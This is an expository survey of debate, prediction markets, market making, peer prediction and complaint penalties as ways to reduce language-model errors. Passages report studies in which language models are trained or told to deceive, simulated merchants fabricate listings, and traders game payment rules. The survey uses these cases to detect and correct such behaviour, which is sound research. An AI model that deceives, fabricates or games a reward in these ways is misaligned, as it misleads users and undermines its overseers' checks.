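Two models with the same misconception can still correct it if they read something new. In *Tool-MAD*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave one debater a searchable collection of Wikipedia articles and the other a web search engine. Each searches for evidence on a claim and rules it true, false or impossible to decide, then reads the other's answer, rewrites its search query and tries again. If they don't agree after three rounds, or a program finds that their answers stray from the evidence or the question, a judge reads the whole exchange and decides.

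The table gives average accuracy on four sets of claims, with 200 from each. In the third row, the system searches once before the debate starts.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no search | 47.0% | 58.4% |
| Debate without search | 52.9% | 45.9% |
| Debate with one search at the start | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| Tool-MAD | 71.0% | 74.0% |

Without search, debate raised one model's score by 6 points and lowered the other's by more than 12. For GPT-4o-mini, most of the improvement came from a single search before the debate. Tool-MAD added another 3 points, but with 800 claims that gain could be chance. For Llama, searching again during the debate seems to have mattered much more.

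Search alone wasn't sufficient. A single GPT-4o-mini that could search the Wikipedia collection scored only 44.0%, often failing because it retrieved irrelevant passages. But that model had one source, and Jeong and colleagues didn't test a single model with both sources and as many searches as the debaters made. Some of the gain they attribute to debate in Tool-MAD may therefore come from reading more.

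The most useful comparison changed only the debaters' search tools. Two GPT-4o-mini debaters without search averaged 52%. When both used the Wikipedia collection, or both used the web, they averaged 63%. When one used Wikipedia and the other used the web, they reached 71%. The debaters were always copies of the same model, so the last 8 points came from giving them different sources.

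## Prediction markets with language models as traders

When debaters read different sources, someone has to decide how much each one's evidence should count. A prediction market does this through prices. It sells shares that pay $1 if a statement turns out to be true and nothing otherwise. If a share costs 50 cents and a trader has good evidence that the statement is 80% likely to be true, each share earns 30 cents on average, and buying stays profitable until the price reaches 80 cents. Traders who know a price is wrong can therefore profit by correcting it, and everyone else can read the corrected price as a probability. In theory, as Wang and Yu (2026) explain in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, the price settles near the probability that the statement is true, given everything the traders know.

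### A market maker that always trades

An exchange where traders bet against one another works badly for obscure questions. There may be nobody to take the other side of a bet, and a cautious trader has reason to wonder whether a willing opponent knows more. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a program that always offers to buy and sell, with a sponsor covering its losses. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, describes it as a simple scoring rule when there are few traders and an automated market maker when there are many.

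The design starts from a proper scoring rule. Each trader replaces the current probability with a new one, collects the score that the new probability earns, and pays the score of the one it replaced. These payments cancel along the chain, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the last score and the first, however many people trade. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that this is equivalent to selling shares at prices set by a formula. In the logarithmic version, if q_i is the number of shares sold so far on outcome i and b is a constant that the sponsor chooses, then

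C = b · ln Σ exp(q_i/b)

price of outcome i = exp(q_i/b) / Σ exp(q_j/b).

A trader pays the amount by which a purchase raises C, and the prices always add up to one.

In a market on whether a statement is true or false, with b = 100 and no shares sold, both prices are 0.5. To raise the price of "true" to 0.8, a trader must buy 100 × ln 4 shares, or about 139. They cost 100 × (ln 5 − ln 2), or about 92 in total and 0.66 each. If the statement is true, the shares pay 139 and the trader gains 47. If it is false, the trader loses 92. The table shows why a trader who assigns the statement a probability of 0.8 should stop buying when the price reaches 0.8.

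| New price | Gain if true | Loss if false | Average profit for this trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 34 | 51 | 16.7 |
| 0.8 | 47 | 92 | 19.3 |
| 0.9 | 59 | 161 | 14.8 |

If all outcomes start at equal prices, the sponsor can lose at most b · ln n, where n is the number of outcomes. For b = 100, this limit is about 69 with two outcomes and 230 with ten. A larger b increases both the rewards for informed traders and the sponsor's potential losses.

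The logarithmic rule also suits long answers, whose claims often depend on one another. Hanson proves that only this rule lets a trader bet on one event given a second event without changing the probability of the second. For example, a trader may know that a court case, if it exists, dates from 1992 and not 1987, but have no idea whether it exists. The trader can correct the date without changing the price of a bet that the case exists. Allowing bets on every combination of claims doesn't raise the sponsor's maximum expected cost, though calculating the prices can become intractable.

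The rule rewards each trader for moving the price to its own estimate, so the final price doesn't necessarily pool the traders' information. A trader that ignores earlier trades overwrites them. If three such traders give a statement probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 and trade in that order, the market closes at 0.4, although their average is 0.63. Pooling requires traders that adjust their estimates to the current price, or budgets too small to move the price all the way.

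### Betting on published statements

In the blog post *News Error Markets*, Hanson proposes attaching such markets to the news, with bets on whether judges would find a particular published claim mistaken. Readers would see the price as a colour: pink for a chance of error above 5%, red above 25%, light green below 0.5%. Authors could signal confidence by making standing offers to bet on their own text, which he calls "truth bonds".

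Hanson proposes paying the judges by taxing the bettors' holdings. If the tax would raise too little, the program gambles all the holdings at once. Suppose the tax would raise $20 and the judges charge $100. The holdings then have a one-in-five chance of growing fivefold, in which case the tax covers the fee. Otherwise, the bettors lose all their holdings. On average, the gamble costs the bettors nothing, and only a fifth of such claims need a ruling. Hanson is unsure whether anyone would pay for such a system, since news readers show little interest in accuracy, but he hopes they might value the prestige of looking careful.

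Works in Progress' *Markets in fact-checking* (2023) argues for bets on social media posts. Twitter users wrote about 6,000 posts a second, so opening markets on even half a percent of them would mean 30 new markets every second. The essay suggests opening a market only after, say, a thousand users ask for one, and paying adjudicators a share of the money. One example is a post that dates William the Conqueror's invasion of England to 1065. A market on that claim would only pay somebody to look up the date, and a search is cheaper.

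Harper and Bambauer (2026) survey related schemes in *100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)*, including the "truth bounties" proposed by Yonathan Arbel and Michael Gilbert. A publisher sets money aside for a claim and forfeits it if a challenger shows that the claim is false. Challengers pay a fee, perhaps a few percent of the bounty, which is meant to discourage frivolous complaints. The bounty works like a confidence target, because a publisher should be surer of a claim when it stands to forfeit more money.

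The closest working precedent is short selling. Until it closed in early 2025, Hindenburg Research investigated companies, bet that their shares would fall, and published its findings. Its founder says the work contributed to nearly 100 civil or criminal charges. However, Hindenburg's bets paid off when the share price fell, so the firm earned its money by convincing investors, whether or not a court later agreed.

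Prediction markets with human traders have a good record on questions that an event eventually settles. Hanson reports that the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people bet on elections, were more accurate than major opinion polls in 451 of 591 comparisons, and that markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official sales forecasts six times out of eight. But according to Works in Progress, one market gave John Roberts only a 1.9% chance on the day before President Bush nominated him to the Supreme Court, presumably because the few people who knew were not trading. On the day before the 2016 presidential election, the PredictIt market sold shares in Clinton for 82 cents and in Trump for 22. Traders should have corrected these prices, which add up to more than a dollar, by betting against both candidates, but PredictIt's low betting limits and high fees made that unattractive.

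Forecasting whether scientific findings will replicate is closer to fact-checking, because the claims are already published. The SCORE programme asked hundreds of researchers how likely each of 3,000 studies was to replicate. As Wang and Yu point out, only a small fraction of the studies will be repeated, so most of the forecasts can never be scored in the usual way.

### Market making as an alternative to debate

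*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a way to train a model to answer questions, based on the idea of a market. The method involves a predictor, a trader and a human judge, and works as follows for a yes-or-no claim.

1. The predictor states the probability that the judge will give the claim after hearing all the arguments.
2. The trader writes whatever argument it expects to move that prediction furthest, in either direction.
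3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new prediction.
4. The two models repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing. The judge then gives a verdict in the light of all the arguments.

During training, the predictor's score depends on how close each of its predictions came to the judge's verdict, and the trader's score depends on how far its argument moved the next prediction. After training, developers discard the trader and keep the predictor.

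Suppose a predictor initially gives the claim "The company made a profit in 2019" a probability of 0.9. The trader quotes a page of the accounts that shows an operating loss, and the prediction drops to 0.2. The trader then does best by quoting the next page, which shows that the sale of a building more than covered the loss, and the prediction returns to 0.85. If nothing else in the accounts would move the prediction, the process ends there. A well-trained predictor would start at 0.85 because it has learned to anticipate both arguments.

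Hubinger's scheme resembles a market in which a trader can influence the event being traded. With a budget of $10 and a price of 0.6, a trader who can raise the true probability to 0.9 buys "yes" shares and expects a profit of $5. A trader who can lower it to 0.3 buys "no" shares and expects a profit of $7.50. If the price is stable, nobody has found a profitable way to move it. In Hubinger's scheme the only way to move the price is to argue, so a stable prediction indicates that no remaining argument would change the judge's mind much.

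Hubinger found that his idea was close to an earlier one by Katja Grace. In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Grace asks how to hire an informed person whom you don't trust to show you all the evidence, assuming you can verify any single piece. She proposes paying them each time you change your mind. If they stop while you still hold the wrong conclusion, they could earn one more payment by showing you the rest, so their most profitable strategy leaves you with the right conclusion. You might cheat by denying that you have changed your mind, so Grace suggests committing yourself to a bet or an action that follows from your current belief.

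Paul Christiano, one of the originators of AI debate, concluded that Grace's scheme was untenable because the liar would release the evidence in tiny pieces. For example, suppose a claim has five facts for it and five against, each fact changes the odds by a factor of three, and the trader earns the total movement in the probability. If the probability starts at 0.5, presenting all the supporting facts together moves it to 0.996, and then presenting all the opposing facts together moves it back, for a total of about 1. Alternating single facts moves the probability between 0.5 and 0.75 ten times, for a total of 2.5. If time runs out after an odd number of facts, the judge ends at 0.75, although the full evidence supports 0.5.

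Hubinger therefore needs a short-sighted trader, which considers only the effect of its next argument. He counts this as an advantage because most proposals for safe training need models that don't plan beyond the current task, and he thinks it is easier to detect whether a model plans ahead at all than to measure how far ahead it plans. He also wants the trader to be able to question earlier copies of itself, so that it can earn a reward by exposing one of its own lies.

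### Where the argument is weakest

Commenters on Hubinger's post raised several objections, the first being that a judge who has stopped changing his mind may still be wrong. Hubinger accepts that some false arguments may persuade people more than any true one, even after they have heard every reply.

Another objection is that a judge can verify less in market making than in debate. If a judge who can only add two numbers at a time wants the sum of a thousand, the honest side in a debate can state the sum of each half, and its opponent must say which is wrong. Repeating this about ten times leads to a single addition that the judge can check. In market making, the judge has no reason to trust the sum of either half and would have to see about a thousand additions. Hubinger replied that the trader could cite the predictor's own answers to the smaller questions. This works if every question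 rests on simpler ones, but it also allows circular arguments. The trader could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend that answer by citing the first. In a debate, the opponent can point out a circle this short.

The procedure may also never settle on the truth. One commenter imagined a judge who wants to know how many of a large number of coins show heads, sees one coin per argument, and assumes that half of the unseen ones do. Each new coin moves the judge's estimate by half a head, so the trader can always earn something by revealing a coin at random. If the predictor gave the true total from the start, the trader would earn nothing. With 1,000 coins, 700 of them heads, and ten arguments, the judge's estimate must end up between 495 and 505, and a predictor rewarded for matching it will learn to predict about 500. Hubinger answers that a trader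 that considers its own effect on the predictor's training isn't short-sighted in his sense, but he concedes that nobody knows how to guarantee a short-sighted trader.

### A test without shares or stakes

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version on 16 models, though they credit the proposal to Cameron Holmes rather than Hubinger. A model judges a claim and gives it a probability. The same model, acting as a trader, then writes one sentence meant to move that probability as far as possible, and the judging model reconsiders. The process ends after ten judgements, or when the last three probabilities are within 0.2 of one another. The table shows how much accuracy changed between the first and final judgements, in percentage points, for some of the models. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and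 ETHICS-Justice asks whether statements about fairness are reasonable.

| | TruthfulQA | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS-Justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | +17.0 | +1.2 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.6 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | +13.7 | +14.7 | +18.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | +5.7 | +6.2 | +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | +2.5 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −0.9 | −0.5 | −2.6 |

Across 16 models and five tests, accuracy rose in 58 cases and fell in 22. The Qwen models gained most, by six to ten points on average, while the GPT and Llama families lost about a point on ETHICS-Justice. Gho and colleagues suggest that middling models benefit most because they can follow an argument but are uncertain enough to change their answer.

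The gains on TruthfulQA are interesting because repeated sampling tends to miss common misconceptions. But the test can't show that a market produced them, since there were no shares, stakes or training, and the judging model gave its own estimate instead of predicting anyone else's. Ten judgements and nine arguments take 19 model calls, while the only baseline used one. A vote among 19 separate answers might have done as well, as voting often did when compared with debate. Gho and colleagues write that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but they report no debate results. Their stopping rule is also loose, since predictions of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60 count as an equilibrium even though the answer has changed from no to yes.

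### How models behave as traders

Markets among people sometimes produce bubbles, in which the price rises far above what the asset is worth. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran a classic bubble experiment with language models as the traders. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. Each period, a share pays either 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. After 30 periods, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. A share is worth 14 throughout the experiment, because its average payment of 0.7 equals 5% interest on 14.

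Henning and colleagues set up markets in which 20 copies of one model traded a share worth 14. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o typically priced it within one unit of that value. Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, GPT-3.5's prices kept rising, and Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 before recovering. These three models missed by between two and five units on average, compared with about 21 for people. When six different models traded in the same market, prices stayed near 14 in two of three runs, and the third had a bubble.

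These are old models, and their successors are probably better at the arithmetic. The more lasting limitation is that every trader could calculate the right price from the instructions. The experiment therefore tests whether models will pay a sensible price, but a fact-checking market has to combine evidence that different traders hold. Henning and colleagues also found that the models' strategies varied less than people's, which is a drawback for combining evidence.

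*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) offers evidence on whether models know enough to correct a market price. Teams of Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 100 Polymarket questions that closed after the model's training data ended. The teams could look up each market's price history but couldn't search the web. The table compares their Brier scores (lower is better) with the score of the market price more than 24 hours before each question closed.

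| | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.152 | – |
| Three stages in sequence (research, analysis, forecast) | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Average of three separate forecasts | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| A planner with three specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until the forecasts agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |

None of the five teams forecast more accurately than the market price. The models didn't trade, but their scores show roughly how they would have fared. If Hanson's scheme used the Brier score, a trader who moved the price to its own forecast would receive the resulting improvement in the score. All five teams made the score worse, so all would have lost on average, even before paying for computation. The team that had to agree would have lost 0.028 points per question, the only loss that comes close to being distinguishable from chance. No difference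 between teams was significant after Nechepurenko and Shuvalov corrected for the number of comparisons. They estimate that confirming the disadvantage of forced agreement would take about 500 questions.

### What a chatbot's answer lacks

An election's result settles the bets on it, but a checker has to rule on a chatbot's statement about an old court case. If the checker is good and cheap enough to use on every claim, the market is unnecessary. A market could still save money by pricing every claim and sending only a random few to the checker, as in Hanson's gamble. For example, Huang and colleagues' checker would cost $232 for a report with 200 claims. Two traders at ten cents each per claim would cost $40, and checking ten random claims would add $12. The traders keep their incentives if the market refunds unchecked bets and raises the stakes to compensate. But the ten-cent price is for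 forecasts from models that couldn't search, and those forecasts may be of little use for an obscure case.

The traders also need different information. If they are copies of one model with the same documents, the first to trade moves the price to the probability they all assign, and the others have no reason to trade. The price is then just one model's confidence, distorted by any misconception the model has learned. As in debate, giving the traders different sources is probably more useful than mixing models from different companies.

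Finally, a model's winnings matter only if they affect its training or carry over to later questions, so that traders who have been right can place larger bets. A single result is weak evidence of whether a trader was knowledgeable or lucky, and the sponsor must pay for computation and subsidies on every question. Such a market could plausibly be worth the expense for a company that answers thousands of similar questions, such as when deliveries will arrive, and later learns the outcomes, but not for a user who asks one question about a stranger's birthday.

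## Rewarding truthful answers when nobody can look up the truth

If nobody can look up a stranger's birthday, nobody can settle a bet on it, so traders have no reason to bet carefully. Scoring rules and penalties for wrong answers have the same problem. Economists and computer scientists have therefore looked for substitutes for ground truth, such as other participants' answers, the last price in a market, evidence from traders, or customer complaints.

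### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Peer prediction rewards an answer according to how well it helps predict other participants' answers. Economists proposed it in 2005 to collect honest feedback from people, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models.

In a talk about the paper, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea by asking how many full turns a circle of radius 1 makes when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The answer is 4, because travelling round the large circle adds a turn, but 3 seems obvious. The problem appeared in the 1982 SAT, and its setters got it wrong. Somebody who knows the answer is 4 can guess that most people will say 3, whereas somebody who believes it is 3 won't expect anyone to say 4. An outsider who can't do the geometry could therefore tell who is better informed by comparing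 their predictions of each other's answers.

In the version for language models, the participants only answer the question, and a separate model, the expert, makes the predictions. One participant acts as the source and another as the target. The expert estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without seeing the source's answer and then after reading it. The source earns

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

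Every participant takes each role in turn, and the expert earns points by a logarithmic scoring rule for its predictions.

Suppose the question is whether a bridge opened in 1931 or 1932. Each model answers correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. The expert initially treats both years as equally likely, so it gives the target a 50% chance of answering 1931. Two models agree when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%), so once the source answers 1931, the expert raises that chance to 68%. If the target also answers 1931, the source earns ln(0.68/0.50) = 0.31 points. If the target answers 1932, the source's score is ln(0.32/0.50) = −0.45.

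| What the source does | Chance of matching the target | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives its real answer | 68% | 0.07 |
| Picks a year at random | 50% | −0.07 |
| Gives the opposite of its real answer | 32% | −0.21 |

Honesty pays best, although nobody ever finds out when the bridge opened.

### What the theorems promise

Qiu and colleagues adapt an earlier proof that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can raise its average score by misreporting if everybody else is honest. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average score, but another can give the same score. For example, if every model in the bridge example swapped the two years, their answers would predict one another exactly as well as before.

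A model is "honest" here if it reports the answer it actually arrived at, even if that answer is wrong, so the theorem is about lying rather than factual error.

The proof also assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about which answers tend to occur together. Models trained on different data won't, so a second theorem relaxes this assumption. It draws everyone's beliefs at random from a common population and shows that honesty is still nearly optimal if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

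(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ).

I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can be associated with another's, and L₀ limits how far two sets of beliefs can differ. |A| is the number of possible answers, ε is the most a participant can gain by lying, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Intuitively, a lie designed to fool one particular expert is unlikely to fool a large and varied pool.

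The required pool is very large. With four possible answers, I₀ + L₀ = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,500 participants and as many experts. If an answer can be any text of up to about a thousand characters, it gives 1.6 million. Smaller pools may work in practice, but experiments would have to show that.

### Repairing a model trained to deceive

In their main experiment, Qiu and colleagues used four copies of Llama 3.1 8B as participants and told one of them to give false but convincing answers. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, a model with about a sixtieth as many parameters. The 37,079 questions came from 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine. The scoring never used the answer key.

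They then tried to repair a copy of Llama that they had trained on 50,000 deceptive answers. They trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same question, to prefer the high-scoring answer over the low-scoring one. This recovered most of the accuracy lost in the deceptive training. Training on a model judge's ratings recovered less, even when the judge was Mistral 7B, which is about fifty times the size of the peer-prediction expert.

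Peer prediction recovered truthful answers from a model that had been trained to deceive, but the same training hardly changed an ordinary Llama model. The second result matters more for hallucination, because the errors users encounter come from ordinary models. The deceptive model had been trained to withhold answers it could still produce, so its recovery doesn't show that peer prediction can remove errors that have another cause.

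Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest participants from deceptive ones without any training. Model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked well even when the participants were over 100 times the size of the expert, and it generally improved as the size gap widened. Their explanation is that a weak expert has to rely on the source's answer, so a lie does more damage to its prediction than to that of a strong expert, which can work out the target's answer by itself.

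The pattern has exceptions. The honest copy of Qwen2.5 7B outscored the deceptive copy on 78.5% of questions with a 360-million-parameter expert, on only 44.3% with a 3-billion-parameter expert, and on 74.1% with an expert the same size as the participants. Anyone using the method would need some questions with known answers to choose the expert, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

Wrong answers proved harder to detect than lies. The table shows the correlation between the score and whether the answer was correct, for experts and judges of different sizes. "Consistency" is a method based on agreement between answers.

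| | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Consistency | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Model judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

With very small models, peer prediction is the best of the three. But someone who can run a 7-billion-parameter judge would do better to ask it directly, and a 7-billion-parameter expert gave wrong answers higher scores than right ones on average. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no variable tend to be low, and that the correlation rises to 0.50 when they average the scores within each subject. That figure is an average, and the correlation varies widely by subject, from 0.82 in biology and 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The general knowledge figure may rest on few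 data points, but invented facts are most common in that subject.

Long answers are also a problem. The participants typically wrote several hundred words, and the score depends on how well the expert predicts every word of the target's text. The reasoning therefore affects the score far more than the conclusion does, and one wrong date would barely change it.

Other researchers have applied the idea differently. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) has several models answer in turn and combines their answers into a final one. It scores each earlier answer by how much it raises the model's probability of producing the final answer, then uses the scores to weight further training. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scores documents instead of models. Its system splits a draft summary into claims, identifies each source's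 position on every claim, and drops sources whose positions don't help predict the others' before rewriting the summary. The paper reports more accurate summaries, but websites that had copied the same mistake would also predict one another well.

### Markets that settle themselves

A market can use the same principle by treating its last price as the truth. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe one in which traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports and state a probability. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few traders receive a flat fee, and every earlier trader's payment depends on whether it moved the probability towards the final report, r:

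r × ln(new/old) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − new)/(1 − old)).

This is Hanson's logarithmic rule with the final report in place of the outcome. A trader that moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 earns 0.33 points if the market closes at 0.9 and loses 0.36 if the market closes at 0.4.

Paying the last traders a flat fee prevents manipulation. If a trader just before the end were scored, it could profit by exaggerating to influence the final report, because two matching reports near certainty score better than two matching cautious ones. Once enough other traders have added evidence, this influence becomes too small to be worth exploiting. Srinivasan and colleagues' formula for how many are enough gives six if each trader's private evidence points the right way 80% of the time. A sponsor who also wants about ten scored traders would then close the market with a probability of 1/16 after each report,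 so that it lasts for 16 reports on average.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium in this market. If all the traders repeat the starting probability, those scored by the rule earn nothing because no report improves on another. The proof assumes that traders are rational, share a common prior, and have evidence that is independent given the truth. Copies of one model, or different models trained on the same web pages, don't meet the independence condition.

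Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiments and call for tests on real questions. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey, describes the closest real case to a self-settling market. A market on scientific replications predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, and its organisers settled it at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. But the traders had expected the real results to settle their bets, so their accuracy is no evidence that self-settling markets work. The survey calls an ordinary market settled this way a bubble, since the shares are worth only what later traders will pay.

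### Paying for evidence

In June 2026, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, proposed to settle the bet with evidence that the traders submit. Their market also starts from Hanson's rule, but the constant that sets the size of the payments, β, falls as good evidence accumulates. A trader who moves the probability of the eventual outcome from q₀ to q₁ and lowers β from β₀ to β₁ receives

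β₁ ln q₁ − β₀ ln q₀.

A trader who submits a document that lowers β from 100 to 90 and leaves the price at 0.5 earns 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 points, whichever way the market settles. At a price of 0.9, the same document would earn 3.3 points on average, because evidence earns less when the question looks nearly settled. The sponsor's maximum loss is the same as under Hanson's rule, with the starting β as the constant.

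Hossain and colleagues prove that when an outside event settles the market, traders do best by stating their true beliefs and handing in all their evidence. Without such an event, the market closes after K pieces of evidence. A program then calculates the share of the evidence that supports each outcome and picks the winning outcome at random, with better-supported outcomes more likely to be picked. A temperature setting controls how random the pick is.

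The randomness is meant to stop traders from hiding evidence that would hurt their own bets, but it makes the draw much less reliable. Suppose traders are betting on which of two models is better at a task, and the evidence is 100 test questions. One model answers 70 correctly and the other 50. At a temperature of 0.1, the better model wins the draw 88% of the time. But if one trader holds ten of the questions, the temperature must be 1 to guarantee that the trader can't shift the result by more than five percentage points, and the better model then wins only 55% of the time. Hossain and colleagues accept that the draw becomes less decisive, but reply that the organiser can ignore it and read the answer directly from the evidence.

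The market still needs a way to reject forged and irrelevant evidence. Hossain and colleagues decided against using peer prediction for this, because the checkers might also hold bets and would approve whatever evidence helped their bets. Instead, a language model judges each submission. Anyone who disagrees can stake money on a challenge, and loses the stake if the model keeps its verdict after reading the counter-argument. Hossain and colleagues describe the model judge as a central point of failure, but they expect better models to reduce the problem. They report no trial of the market with either people or models.

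### Penalties based on complaints

Yang, Wang and colleagues (July 2026) tested their mechanism on language models in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*. They simulated an online marketplace in which the models wrote product listings and competed for buyers. Even when the models were instructed to be honest, their fabrication rates were 63–80%. The platform couldn't check the products and saw only how often buyers complained, and some complaints were mistaken.

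Yang and colleagues lower a merchant's reputation, r, which runs from 0 to 1, by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

after each round, where D is the complaint rate and c sets the overall severity. The threshold τ, about 7.5%, forgives the mistaken complaints that honest merchants also receive. With λ at about 3.6, an excess complaint costs a top-rated merchant 4.6 times as much as one with no reputation, to compensate for buyers' tendency to check trusted sellers less. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89–96% under the other penalties in the test.

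The penalty alone barely changed how much the models fabricated. Adding a short note to a merchant's prompt after its rating fell had a larger effect. The note was an instruction to watch its reputation and sales and reconsider what might have reduced them. When the note stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for two open models, by 17 points for GPT-4.1-mini and by 34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A neutral note at the same moments had no effect. Explaining in every round how fabrication would hurt sales left the rate near 50%.

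Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest. Their design doesn't fully support this, because no group received the same note without a penalty. They also mention that when a version of the note appeared in every round, merchants became honest even when there was no penalty for lying, so the note's wording may explain much of the effect.

For chatbots, the main obstacle is that misled users may not know to complain. A buyer finds out that a "waterproof" jacket leaks, but someone given an invented birthday may never learn that it is wrong. Yang and colleagues derive what share of its claims a calculating merchant can fabricate without being penalised. If 5% of satisfied customers complain by mistake and the platform tolerates an overall complaint rate of up to 7.5%, that share is 0.025/(p − 0.05), where p is the chance that a misled customer complains.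 The merchant can fabricate 4.5% of its claims if p is 60%, half if p is 10%, and all of them if p is 7.5% or less.

### When all the models have learned the same falsehood

Complaints at least come from someone's experience of the product, whereas peer prediction and self-settling markets rely only on participants' beliefs. If many models have learned the same falsehood, it predicts their answers as well as a truth would.

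Suppose the bridge opened in 1931, but a widely copied web page gives 1932, so 80% of the models say 1932. The expert doesn't know this and scores the answers as before. On average, a model that says 1932 matches its target 80% of the time and earns 0.16 points, while a model that correctly says 1931 matches 20% of the time and loses 0.30. If all the models say 1932, each earns 0.31, the same as if they had all said 1931.

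The self-settling market does no better at rewarding truthful answers. Suppose the price of "1932" is 0.9 and a trader who has seen the bridge's opening notice moves it to 0.2. If later traders trust the web page and the market closes at 0.9 again, the informed trader loses 1.15 points. The trader would have gained 2.08 points if the market had been settled by the facts.

Models agree on wrong answers often enough to matter. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models all gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions (5.7%) about the world's writing systems. Small models' errors on estimation questions also correlate, at 0.6 to 0.8, in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026). *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that polling models did not consistently improve accuracy on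 five benchmarks, even with 25 times the compute of a single answer.

Agreement can still help identify right answers. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) found that, for four of five small models, agreement with two large models from other families predicted whether an answer was right better than agreement among the small model's own samples did. For Llama 3 8B, agreement with the large models ranked a right answer above a wrong one 81% of the time, compared with 76% for agreement among its own samples. Other models help when they have information that the model lacks, which they don't in the bridge example.

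Qiu and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, that peer prediction might just reward similarity to an honest majority. Weak experts still did well when the participants came from three model families and, in a separate test, when there were equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. Results were similar with a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people. When deceptive models made up at least half of a group of four, a Mistral 7B expert rewarded the deception, but a 360-million-parameter expert usually still favoured honesty.

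These are good replies to the worry about lying. But the tests measure whether the scores differ between an honest model and a deceptive copy that has learned the same facts. They don't cover the case where every model is honest but wrong.

A better reply is that, in the circle puzzle, a participant that writes freely can say "Most people answer 3, but it is 4". This helps the expert predict the others' mistake and should earn a good score, but it works only if the model knows the mistake is common. Also, the model earns the points for mentioning 3, so it could earn them without adding the correction.

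In their talk, Qiu and colleagues concede a related weakness. A participant earns nothing for reporting something that no other participant or expert knows anything about. They suggest using a large and diverse group, so that no participant can be sure it is the only one that knows, but they call this a heuristic rather than a robust solution.

A direct test of peer prediction would use four honest models from different companies. Researchers would select questions on which three of the models independently make the same mistake and the fourth has read a document with the right answer, so a majority vote always fails. They would add an equal number on which the three are right and the fourth has read a false document, so the vote always succeeds. If peer prediction scores the right answer highest on a substantial share of the first set and loses fewer questions than that on the second, it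 does better than a vote on these questions. If it follows the vote, training on its scores would teach the model that had read the right document to repeat the others' mistake.

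## Training a model on the checker's verdicts

The checks described so far run after the model has answered, so someone pays for them on every question. A developer can instead run the checker during training and reward answers that pass, so that the finished model makes fewer errors before anyone checks. Most recent work does this with reinforcement learning, usually in a form known as GRPO (group relative policy optimization):

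1. The model answers a training question several times.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward, such as one point if it matches the answer key.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.
5. It repeats these steps with new questions and the adjusted model.

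Many developers add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

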